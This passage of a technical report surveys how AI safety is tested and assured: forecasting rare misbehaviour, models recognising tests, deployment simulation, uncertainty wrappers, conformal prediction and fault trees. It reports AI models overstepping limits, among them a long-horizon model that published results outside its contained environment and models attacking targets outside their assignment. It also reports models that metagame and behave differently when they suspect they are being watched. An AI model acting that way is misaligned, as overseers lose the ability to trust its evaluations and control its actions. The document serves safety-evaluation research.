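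The selection also distorts comparisons between models. If a prompt is in the set because the old model failed on it, a new model will probably do better on it, even if it fails as often as the old one on other requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well OpenAI's Challenging Prompts predicted changes in misbehaviour rates between successive GPT-5 models. For types of misbehaviour whose rate in real traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, which is little better than chance.

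Real conversations are also longer than many tests. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

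Suppose a model misbehaves on one request in a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 tests is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 1%. If the released model then handles 10 million requests a day, it will fail ten times a day on average. By the $3/b$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure, and a model that passed could still fail almost ten times a day.

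Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a harmless answer today might produce a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. They call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, $p$. A few prompts usually have much higher values than the rest, and the method estimates how high the values would go in a larger collection of prompts:

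1. Draw a sample of prompts from the distribution expected in use. The experiments mostly used 100 to 1,000.
2. Estimate $p$ for each prompt, either by generating many answers and counting the bad ones or by calculating the probability of one particular bad answer from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A higher score means a riskier prompt.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find $S$, the share of prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, $S$ is 0.001 for the highest score and 0.01 for the tenth. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, through the ten points.
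5. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ prompts, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Convert it back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, $\ln S$ falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

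As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth riskiest has $p = 10^{-4}$ and the riskiest has $p = 10^{-3}$. If the line passes through both, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the riskiest prompt's exponent by 3/4. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have $p = 10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%, and the riskiest of a million about 5%. Trying each of the original 1,000 prompts once would probably not have produced the behavior at all.

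The same line can forecast how many prompts will exceed a chosen risk level and the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every prompt once. That chance is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, and it can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a bad answer. With a million prompts at $p = 10^{-6}$ each, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

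| Forecast | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the side of caution more often. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

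Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would exceed $p = 0.5$. That experiment covered only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and needed at least a million answers.

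The method assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two differ, for instance when attackers adapt their prompts to the model. The sample must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to fall on the straight part of the curve. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to billions of requests relies on the line staying straight well beyond the range they tested.

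### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of its models is better at noticing when it is being tested. The clues include inconsistent answers from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

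Researchers measure recognition in several ways, and the results differ enormously. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2:

- A separate copy of the model read a transcript and judged whether it came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.
- A monitoring model read the written reasoning that GPT-5.2 produced before its answers, looking for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test samples and 0.018% of real conversations.
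- Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that are not part of the scenario. It found this in 62% to 76% of alignment test samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

The first figure measures what the model can detect when asked. It doesn't show that the model was reasoning about tests while it worked.

In a joint paper of September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied how this awareness develops during an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the share of alignment test samples in which the model explicitly mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, even though the run did not train the model on such tests. In one test,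 metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model was not simply writing more.

Anthropic also looks inside its models. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs connect recognition of a test to a specific choice. The newest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic use different measures, so they can't be compared with each other:

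| Model | Measure | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning mentions a test, in Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7%, at the lower effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning mentions a test, in simulated programming tasks | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8%; original traffic: 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal score of 6 or more, in Anthropic's behavioural audits | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

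The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than for GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task with a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

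Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Anthropic again reported only modest effects for the later Opus 4.8. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

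Recognising that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is in use. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Hsu and Arnesen, who compared six models in a test called "Respecting Warnings" with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred the test's purpose, but in 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The wrong guess may not have caused all of that difference, since a confusing scenario could lead to both a wrong guess and a failure. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

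OpenAI checked whether recognising tests could explain why GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated programming tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned a test in its reasoning. Explicit recognition therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated recognition still could. Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, found awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at maximum effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

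A model can also mistake real use for a test. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises, the model attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation, so the result may be weak evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their assignment.

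### What written reasoning leaves unclear

Most of these measurements rely on the model's written reasoning, which is hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and sometimes wavered between beliefs. It also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. A monitor that searches for the word "test" would miss these words, and the researchers noticed them only after extensive reading by hand.

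The amount of such reasoning also depends on what the model stands to gain. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. Signs of awareness in its reasoning increased during training. When they said instead that a low score would block its release, these signs did not increase, although the model had just as much reason to believe it was being evaluated. A count of these signs therefore reflects the model's incentives as well as its beliefs.

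A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, as Anthropic reports Claude Mythos 5 sometimes does. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the experimental run to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether safety training gave the model better motives or taught it to stop writing its metagaming down.

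### Tests built from production traffic

One remedy for both unrepresentative prompts and recognition is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI described such production evaluations in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and found far less awareness than in its usual tests before release. Williams and colleagues then used a method of this kind, *deployment simulation*, to predict how often a new model would misbehave, and compared the predictions with what happened after release:

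1. Draw conversations at random from the current model's recent traffic and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then fix the grading instructions for every kind.
4. Use the share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real traffic with the same instructions and compare.

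This amounts to sampling from the old model's operational profile and assuming that the new model's will be similar. The study covered 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they updated the method after the model's release. They made the predictions for earlier models retrospectively.

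Deployment simulation was right 92% of the time on the comparison where the Challenging Prompts had been right 54% of the time. Its predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, though, so last month's rates would presumably correlate well too. For GPT-5.4, the method did not beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same. It was more useful when rates changed. Of the 11 rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted 8 more closely than that assumption did.

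The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The researchers looked for the cause by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own traffic, so any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

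The simulated conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. All three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that keep changing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When a judge compared real and simulated versions of the same task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Astra's 53% reduction in serious flags comes from this simulation, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, even if the flags are independent.

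Outside researchers don't have access to a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for rough estimates. OpenAI points out that people who agreed to share their chats may have left out sensitive uses.

Simulations can still miss rare behaviours. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A natural next step would be to draw the prompts for Jones and colleagues' method from real traffic. That still wouldn't reveal failures that arise only when people use a new model for things the old one couldn't do.

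### The long-horizon model of 2026

OpenAI ran into that problem with a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes what happened when employees began using the model under monitoring. In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's rules asked for a submission to a public website, so the model published its results there, going outside the closed environment that was supposed to contain it. Earlier models had given up on that step, but this one kept trying for an hour.

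OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. A test that ends after a few minutes can't reveal what a model will try after an hour of failed attempts. Many of the company's safety controls also judged one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can have a result that nobody would have approved. (Ordinary errors accumulate over long tasks too.)

OpenAI paused internal use and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It restored limited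 access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI also reports that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. Most tests lack this kind of evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say how many tasks the model completed after its return. Without that number, readers can't use the $3/b$ rule to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the several weeks without a serious incident. The replays were also inexact, because the model did not always attempt the same action again.

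Tests made from incidents can lose their value once developers train models to pass them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this process may keep selecting for models that base their behaviour on whether someone is monitoring them. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built such a test and tried to avoid training models to pass it. The test gives a model extremely hard security problems and plants a tempting target outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. Although OpenAI had not built training exercises to match the test, both models metagamed much more in it than in simulated everyday work. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the problem had been made impossible on purpose.

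## Attaching an uncertainty estimate to each output

The port classifier's estimated miss rate of 4.5% is an average over conditions in which it performs very differently. The vehicle could drive at full speed by day, slow down at night and call a human operator when visibility is very poor. With only the average, its designers must choose one speed for all conditions, which will be needlessly slow by day or dangerously fast at night. To vary the speed in this way, the controller (the software that steers and brakes) needs an estimate of how likely the classifier is to be wrong about the current image.

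### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 with each answer. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, warn that these scores mostly aren't real probabilities that the answer is correct and tend to be too high, because they come from the training data. Kläs also distrusts the scores because many training methods discard the information that an image has a low resolution. That information doesn't help a model recognise the object in the image, but it is a good sign that the answer may be wrong.

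Developers can correct some overconfidence after training with *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. They can also build a *deep ensemble* by training several copies of the model with different seeds and averaging their probabilities. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested such methods on increasingly distorted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration on distorted data. Ensembles usually performed best on the distorted data.

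Results for newer models are mixed. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. In the most encouraging study, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current vision models had a lower ECE on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, than on data like their training data, whereas older models had a higher ECE on ImageNet-V2. The current models may have improved partly because a shift in the data tends to push models towards overconfidence, which improves the calibration of a model that was underconfident to begin with.

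Other results are much worse. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected classifiers had an ECE above 55% when they moved from photographs to sketches of the same kinds of object. A model that gave every answer 80% confidence but was right 25% of the time would have an ECE of 55%. The paper's correction often reduced the ECE to below 15%. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, generally makes it more accurate but mostly overconfident. A well-calibrated model may therefore become poorly calibrated when a buyer fine-tunes it.

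The standard corrections are unpredictable too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested them on models for satellite images. Under the strongest shift, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi-v2-300's ECE by 5.7 percentage points but raised DOFA-Base's by 5.8. Ensembles improved calibration for most of the models, in one case by 18 points, but made Prithvi's slightly worse. An engineer needs labelled data from the new conditions to check whether either correction helps.

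### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed estimating the uncertainty outside the model. Their wrapper is separate software that treats the model as a black box and adds an uncertainty estimate to each output. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. *Choose quality factors.* These are measurable conditions that could make an answer less reliable, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. The measurements can come from sources that the model doesn't use, such as a rain sensor.
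2. *Split labelled data with a decision tree.* Developers run the model on labelled inputs and record which answers are wrong. An algorithm then finds the yes-or-no questions about the quality factors that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Each final group of inputs is a *leaf*.
3. *Calculate a bound for each leaf.* Developers sort new labelled data into the leaves, count the errors and calculate an upper confidence bound, $u$, on the error rate. These data must be representative of actual use. They must also be new, because the algorithm chose the questions that worked best on the earlier data, partly by chance.
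4. *Estimate scope compliance.* The wrapper estimates the probability $p_{\text{out}}$ that the input lies outside the model's intended conditions, for example from the vehicle's location.
5. *Combine the two.* The total uncertainty is $u(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}$.

The formula assumes the worst case, that every answer outside the scope is wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption because nobody can test a representative sample of the infinitely many inputs outside the scope.

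### One leaf of the port's tree

Suppose one leaf of the port's tree contains night images from a camera with a dirty lens. Staff deleted such images from the original data, so the engineers label 200 new ones that show obstacles. The classifier misses 30 of them, or 15%. The exact 95% upper bound is the miss rate $u$ at which 30 or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{30}\binom{200}{k}\,u^k(1-u)^{200-k}=0.05$$

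The bound for the dirty lens is 19.8%. The original test, with a clean lens, gives bounds of 1.2% by day and 9.6% at night. At 99.9% confidence, the dirty-lens bound rises to 24.2%. A high confidence level makes sense for a tree with many leaves, because with 20 leaves and 95% bounds, about one bound may be too low.

Suppose also that the engineers have excluded fog from the operational design domain, and the wrapper estimates a 2% chance that the current image shows fog. The total uncertainty is then 0.198 × 0.98 + 0.02, or 21.4%. If a visibility sensor reports fog with certainty, the total uncertainty is 100%.

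Like the earlier miss rates, the 19.8% applies only to images that show an obstacle. If one image in 50 shows an obstacle and there are no false alarms, only about 0.4% of the "clear" answers would be wrong at that miss rate. Designers who set a limit on "uncertainty" need to specify whether they mean the probability of missing an obstacle or the probability that a "clear" answer is wrong.

Near-identical images weaken this bound, as they did the earlier margins. If the 200 images include ten near-identical images of each of 20 obstacles, the engineers effectively have 3 misses in 20, and the 95% bound is 34.4%.

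The scope estimate is harder to justify than the leaf bound. Kläs and colleagues note that it usually requires expert judgement. They accept a location check in a quantitative safety argument, because engineers can estimate how often it works. They question including novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike the test data, in such an argument, because there is no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs to test them on. They still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

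### How well wrappers have worked

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, where Kläs works, carried out all the evaluations below, so independent tests would be valuable. The evaluations use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. A useful baseline is the score a method would get by always stating the overall error rate.

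Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, simulated a car in a town where pedestrians crossed the road. Their wrapper used factors such as distance and weather to estimate how likely the object detector YOLOv3 was to overlook a pedestrian. Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.203 for the baseline (lower is better).

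A tree has sharp boundaries, so its estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues therefore tried five smoother alternatives. The best was a random forest, which averages many trees and had a slightly lower Brier score (0.119) than the single tree. But the part of the score due to underestimated error rates rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.059, so the single tree is safer despite its jumps.

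A vehicle usually takes several images of an object as it approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) examined how combining the classifications of such images affects errors, using series of ten images of German traffic signs with realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other defects added. A majority vote over the classifications so far reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

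The vote also needs an uncertainty estimate. Multiplying the uncertainties of the individual images, so that three images at 20% each give 0.8%, is correct only if the errors are independent. If the lens is dirty in all three images, the classifier will probably repeat its mistake. Groß and colleagues instead built a second tree with extra factors from the series. The two most useful were the share of answers that agreed with the vote and the summed certainty of those answers.

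| Uncertainty estimate for the vote | Brier score | Part due to underestimated error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Always stating the average error rate gives a baseline of 0.0526, and taking the highest uncertainty did worse than that. The time-series wrapper improved on the baseline by about a third, and the estimate from the current image by only 5%. For 65.9% of cases, the time-series wrapper could state an uncertainty of just 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

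These results apply only within the intended scope, because Groß and colleagues included no images from outside it and built no scope model. Their calibration data also came from only 392 series, each used under 28 simulated conditions. This produced more than 100,000 images, but far fewer were independent, so the true confidence may be below 99.9%.

Jöckel and colleagues put wrappers around models that identify types of immune cell in blood samples, and used the results to calculate a range for the share of each type in a sample. Most ranges included the true share, but some were too narrow. They suspect the cause was dependence between cells, since the 2.3 million cells in the calibration data came from just 33 samples. They add that collecting enough independent cells would require an unrealistic number of samples.

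### Conformal prediction

A wrapper takes the model's answer as given and estimates its uncertainty. In conformal prediction, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the user fixes the confidence level in advance and the method adjusts the prediction to it. The result is a set of answers that contains the correct one with the chosen probability, called the *coverage*. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s and describes a version that retrains the model for every candidate answer. A cheaper version trains it only once. With it, the port engineers could aim to recognise 99% of obstacle images as follows:

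1. Set aside 999 labelled obstacle images that played no part in training.
2. Give each image a *nonconformity score*, here 1 minus the classifier's score for "obstacle". A high value means that the classifier barely recognised the obstacle.
3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and use the 990th as the threshold. With $n$ images and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
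4. For each new image, include "obstacle" in the set if the nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold. The vehicle brakes whenever the set includes "obstacle".

This works because a new obstacle image, if it comes from the same source as the other 999, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of taking one of the first 990. The $n+1$ counts the new image along with the $n$ calibration images, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes it as a correction for the finite size of the calibration set.

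The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Even a very inaccurate classifier would reach 99% coverage, but its threshold would be so lenient that the vehicle would repeatedly brake when the tarmac ahead was empty.

Coverage is an average over all obstacle images. If 90% of the 999 images were taken in daylight, the vehicle might recognise 99.5% of obstacles by day and only 94.5% at night, and still average 99%. The engineers could set a separate threshold for night images, but guaranteeing coverage for each group requires a calibration set for each group (*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, 2024). At 99% coverage, each set needs at least 99 images. They cannot calibrate a threshold for each individual image this way, because they have no labelled copies of it to rank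 it against.

The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 images, about one set in twenty would produce a threshold whose true coverage is 98.4% or lower. A wrapper's bound accounts for this variation between sets through its confidence level.

### When conditions change

In the port, half the obstacles appear at night, so the threshold above would recognise only 97% of them, and the vehicle would miss three times as many as planned. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise warns that conformal prediction may lose its coverage under a distribution shift.

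*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the average by giving each calibration image an importance weight. In the port, the weight is again 0.56 by day and 5 at night. The method also gives the new image a weight, and treats its nonconformity score as the highest possible. The threshold is the lowest score such that calibration images with that score or lower make up at least 99% of the total weight.

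With 899 day images and 100 night images, the total weight is about 1,004 when the new image is from the night. The 1% allowance is therefore about 10, and the new image uses half of it, leaving room for only one night image above the threshold. With fewer than about 495 calibration images in the same proportions, a new night image would exceed the allowance on its own, and the vehicle would have to treat every night image as a possible obstacle. The calibration still doesn't cover fog if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

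Weights can't correct for a concept shift. Suppose the port decides that vehicles must also stop for hoses on the ground, which they used to drive over. If hoses make up 4% of obstacles under the new rule and the classifier never reports them, coverage falls from 99% to about 95%. The images look the same as before, so weights based on image content or the time of day would not change.

Adaptive versions use feedback instead. The best-known one, from Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), adjusts the permitted miss rate after every labelled output:

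$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the current threshold, and $e_t$ is 1 if the correct answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ controls how quickly $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 1% to about 0.5%, and it takes 99 successes to return it to 1%.

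The average miss rate approaches 1% no matter how the data change, but it does so slowly. After $T$ labelled outputs, it is guaranteed to be within roughly $1/(\gamma T)$ of 1%, which is 2 percentage points after 10,000 outputs and 0.2 points after 100,000. The average can also be close to 1% even if it includes a bad period. The vehicle might keep missing hoses and make up for it by braking more readily for everything else. The method also needs somebody to report each miss promptly, which is difficult if nobody noticed the hose.

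### Choosing between the two methods

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Upper bound on the probability that one answer is wrong | Set of answers with a chosen coverage |
| Main assumption | Independent calibration data that represent use within each leaf | Calibration data and new inputs from the same source, or correct weights |
| Labelled data | One set for the tree and another for the bounds, such as 200 inputs per leaf | One held-out set, or one per group |
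| Use by a controller | Compare the bound with a limit that depends on speed or danger | Act safely for every answer in the set |

A wrapper is less affected by changes in how often each condition occurs. If nights become more common in the port, the bound for each leaf remains valid as long as the nights themselves stay similar, but a single conformal threshold loses coverage. Concept shift can invalidate both methods.

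*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to individual cases.

A wrapper suits the port better for deciding whether to slow down, because the designers can permit 20% uncertainty at walking pace and 2% at full speed without recalibrating anything. A set is more useful when there are several possible answers. If the set contains both "person" and "container", the controller can keep the distance that a person requires.

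Kläs and colleagues calculate how much a monitor's warnings can raise the miss rate permitted for a model, using an invented example of a car that must recognise stop signs. At most 0.2% of signs may go unrecognised without a warning. Allowing for a 0.05% chance of being out of scope, the model itself may miss about 0.15%. If a monitor flags 85 of 200 misses, the engineers can claim with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least about 30%, so the model may miss about 0.21%. The calculation leaves out false alarms. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss, but the constant warnings would make the car unusable.

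Wrong labels can easily cancel such a gain. Without a monitor or any allowance for out-of-scope use, the model could miss up to 148 signs in a test of 100,000 images and still meet the target. If 0.1% of the labels might be wrong, and each wrong label might hide a miss, the limit falls to 63 misses.

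## Working out the effect on the whole system

To turn a bound on the classifier's error rate into a bound on the vehicle's accident rate, engineers need a model of how the parts work together. Some misses do no harm because the radar detects the obstacle or a later image shows it more clearly, and a correct detection does not help if the brakes fail. The model's assumptions can change the result by several powers of ten, even when everyone agrees on the classifier's error rate.

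### From a hazard to a demand on the detector

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks an accident down into its causes. The accident is the top event, and the basic events at the bottom are failures of single parts, such as a misclassification or a broken propeller. Gates connect the levels. With an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough. If two events are independent and have probabilities $p$ and $q$, an AND gate gives $pq$ and an OR gate gives $p+q-pq$, which is close to $p+q$ when both are small. Engineers can work up from the basic events to the probability of the accident, or start with an accident rate they would tolerate and work down to the failure rate allowed for each part.

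*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* works down in this way for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables without a pilot. Dong and colleagues simulated the vehicle in a wave tank with six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. The object detector YOLOv3 had to recognise them. The analysis takes five steps:

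1. *List what the mission requires.* The vehicle must recognise every asset it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from each asset and dock safely.
2. *Look for deviations.* The authors use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team takes each flow of data between modules and applies guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". A wrong value on its way from the detector to the path planner can come from a misclassification, and it can lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection.
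3. *Link causes to consequences.* A chain of intermediate events connects, for example, the misclassification of an asset to the loss of a safe distance from it.
4. *Merge the chains into a fault tree.* Each chain becomes one path through the tree, and the team chooses a gate wherever paths meet.
5. *Put numbers on the events.* The team sets a tolerable probability for the top event and tries different failure rates for the parts until the tree gives an acceptable result.

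The study could not complete the fifth step. It proposes basing the target on human divers and remote operators, who presumably did such inspections before. French railway law similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. But the study lacked statistics on how often divers and operators fail, so it sets no failure rate for the detector and cannot establish whether the detector was good enough. It calls on everyone involved with such vehicles to start collecting these data.

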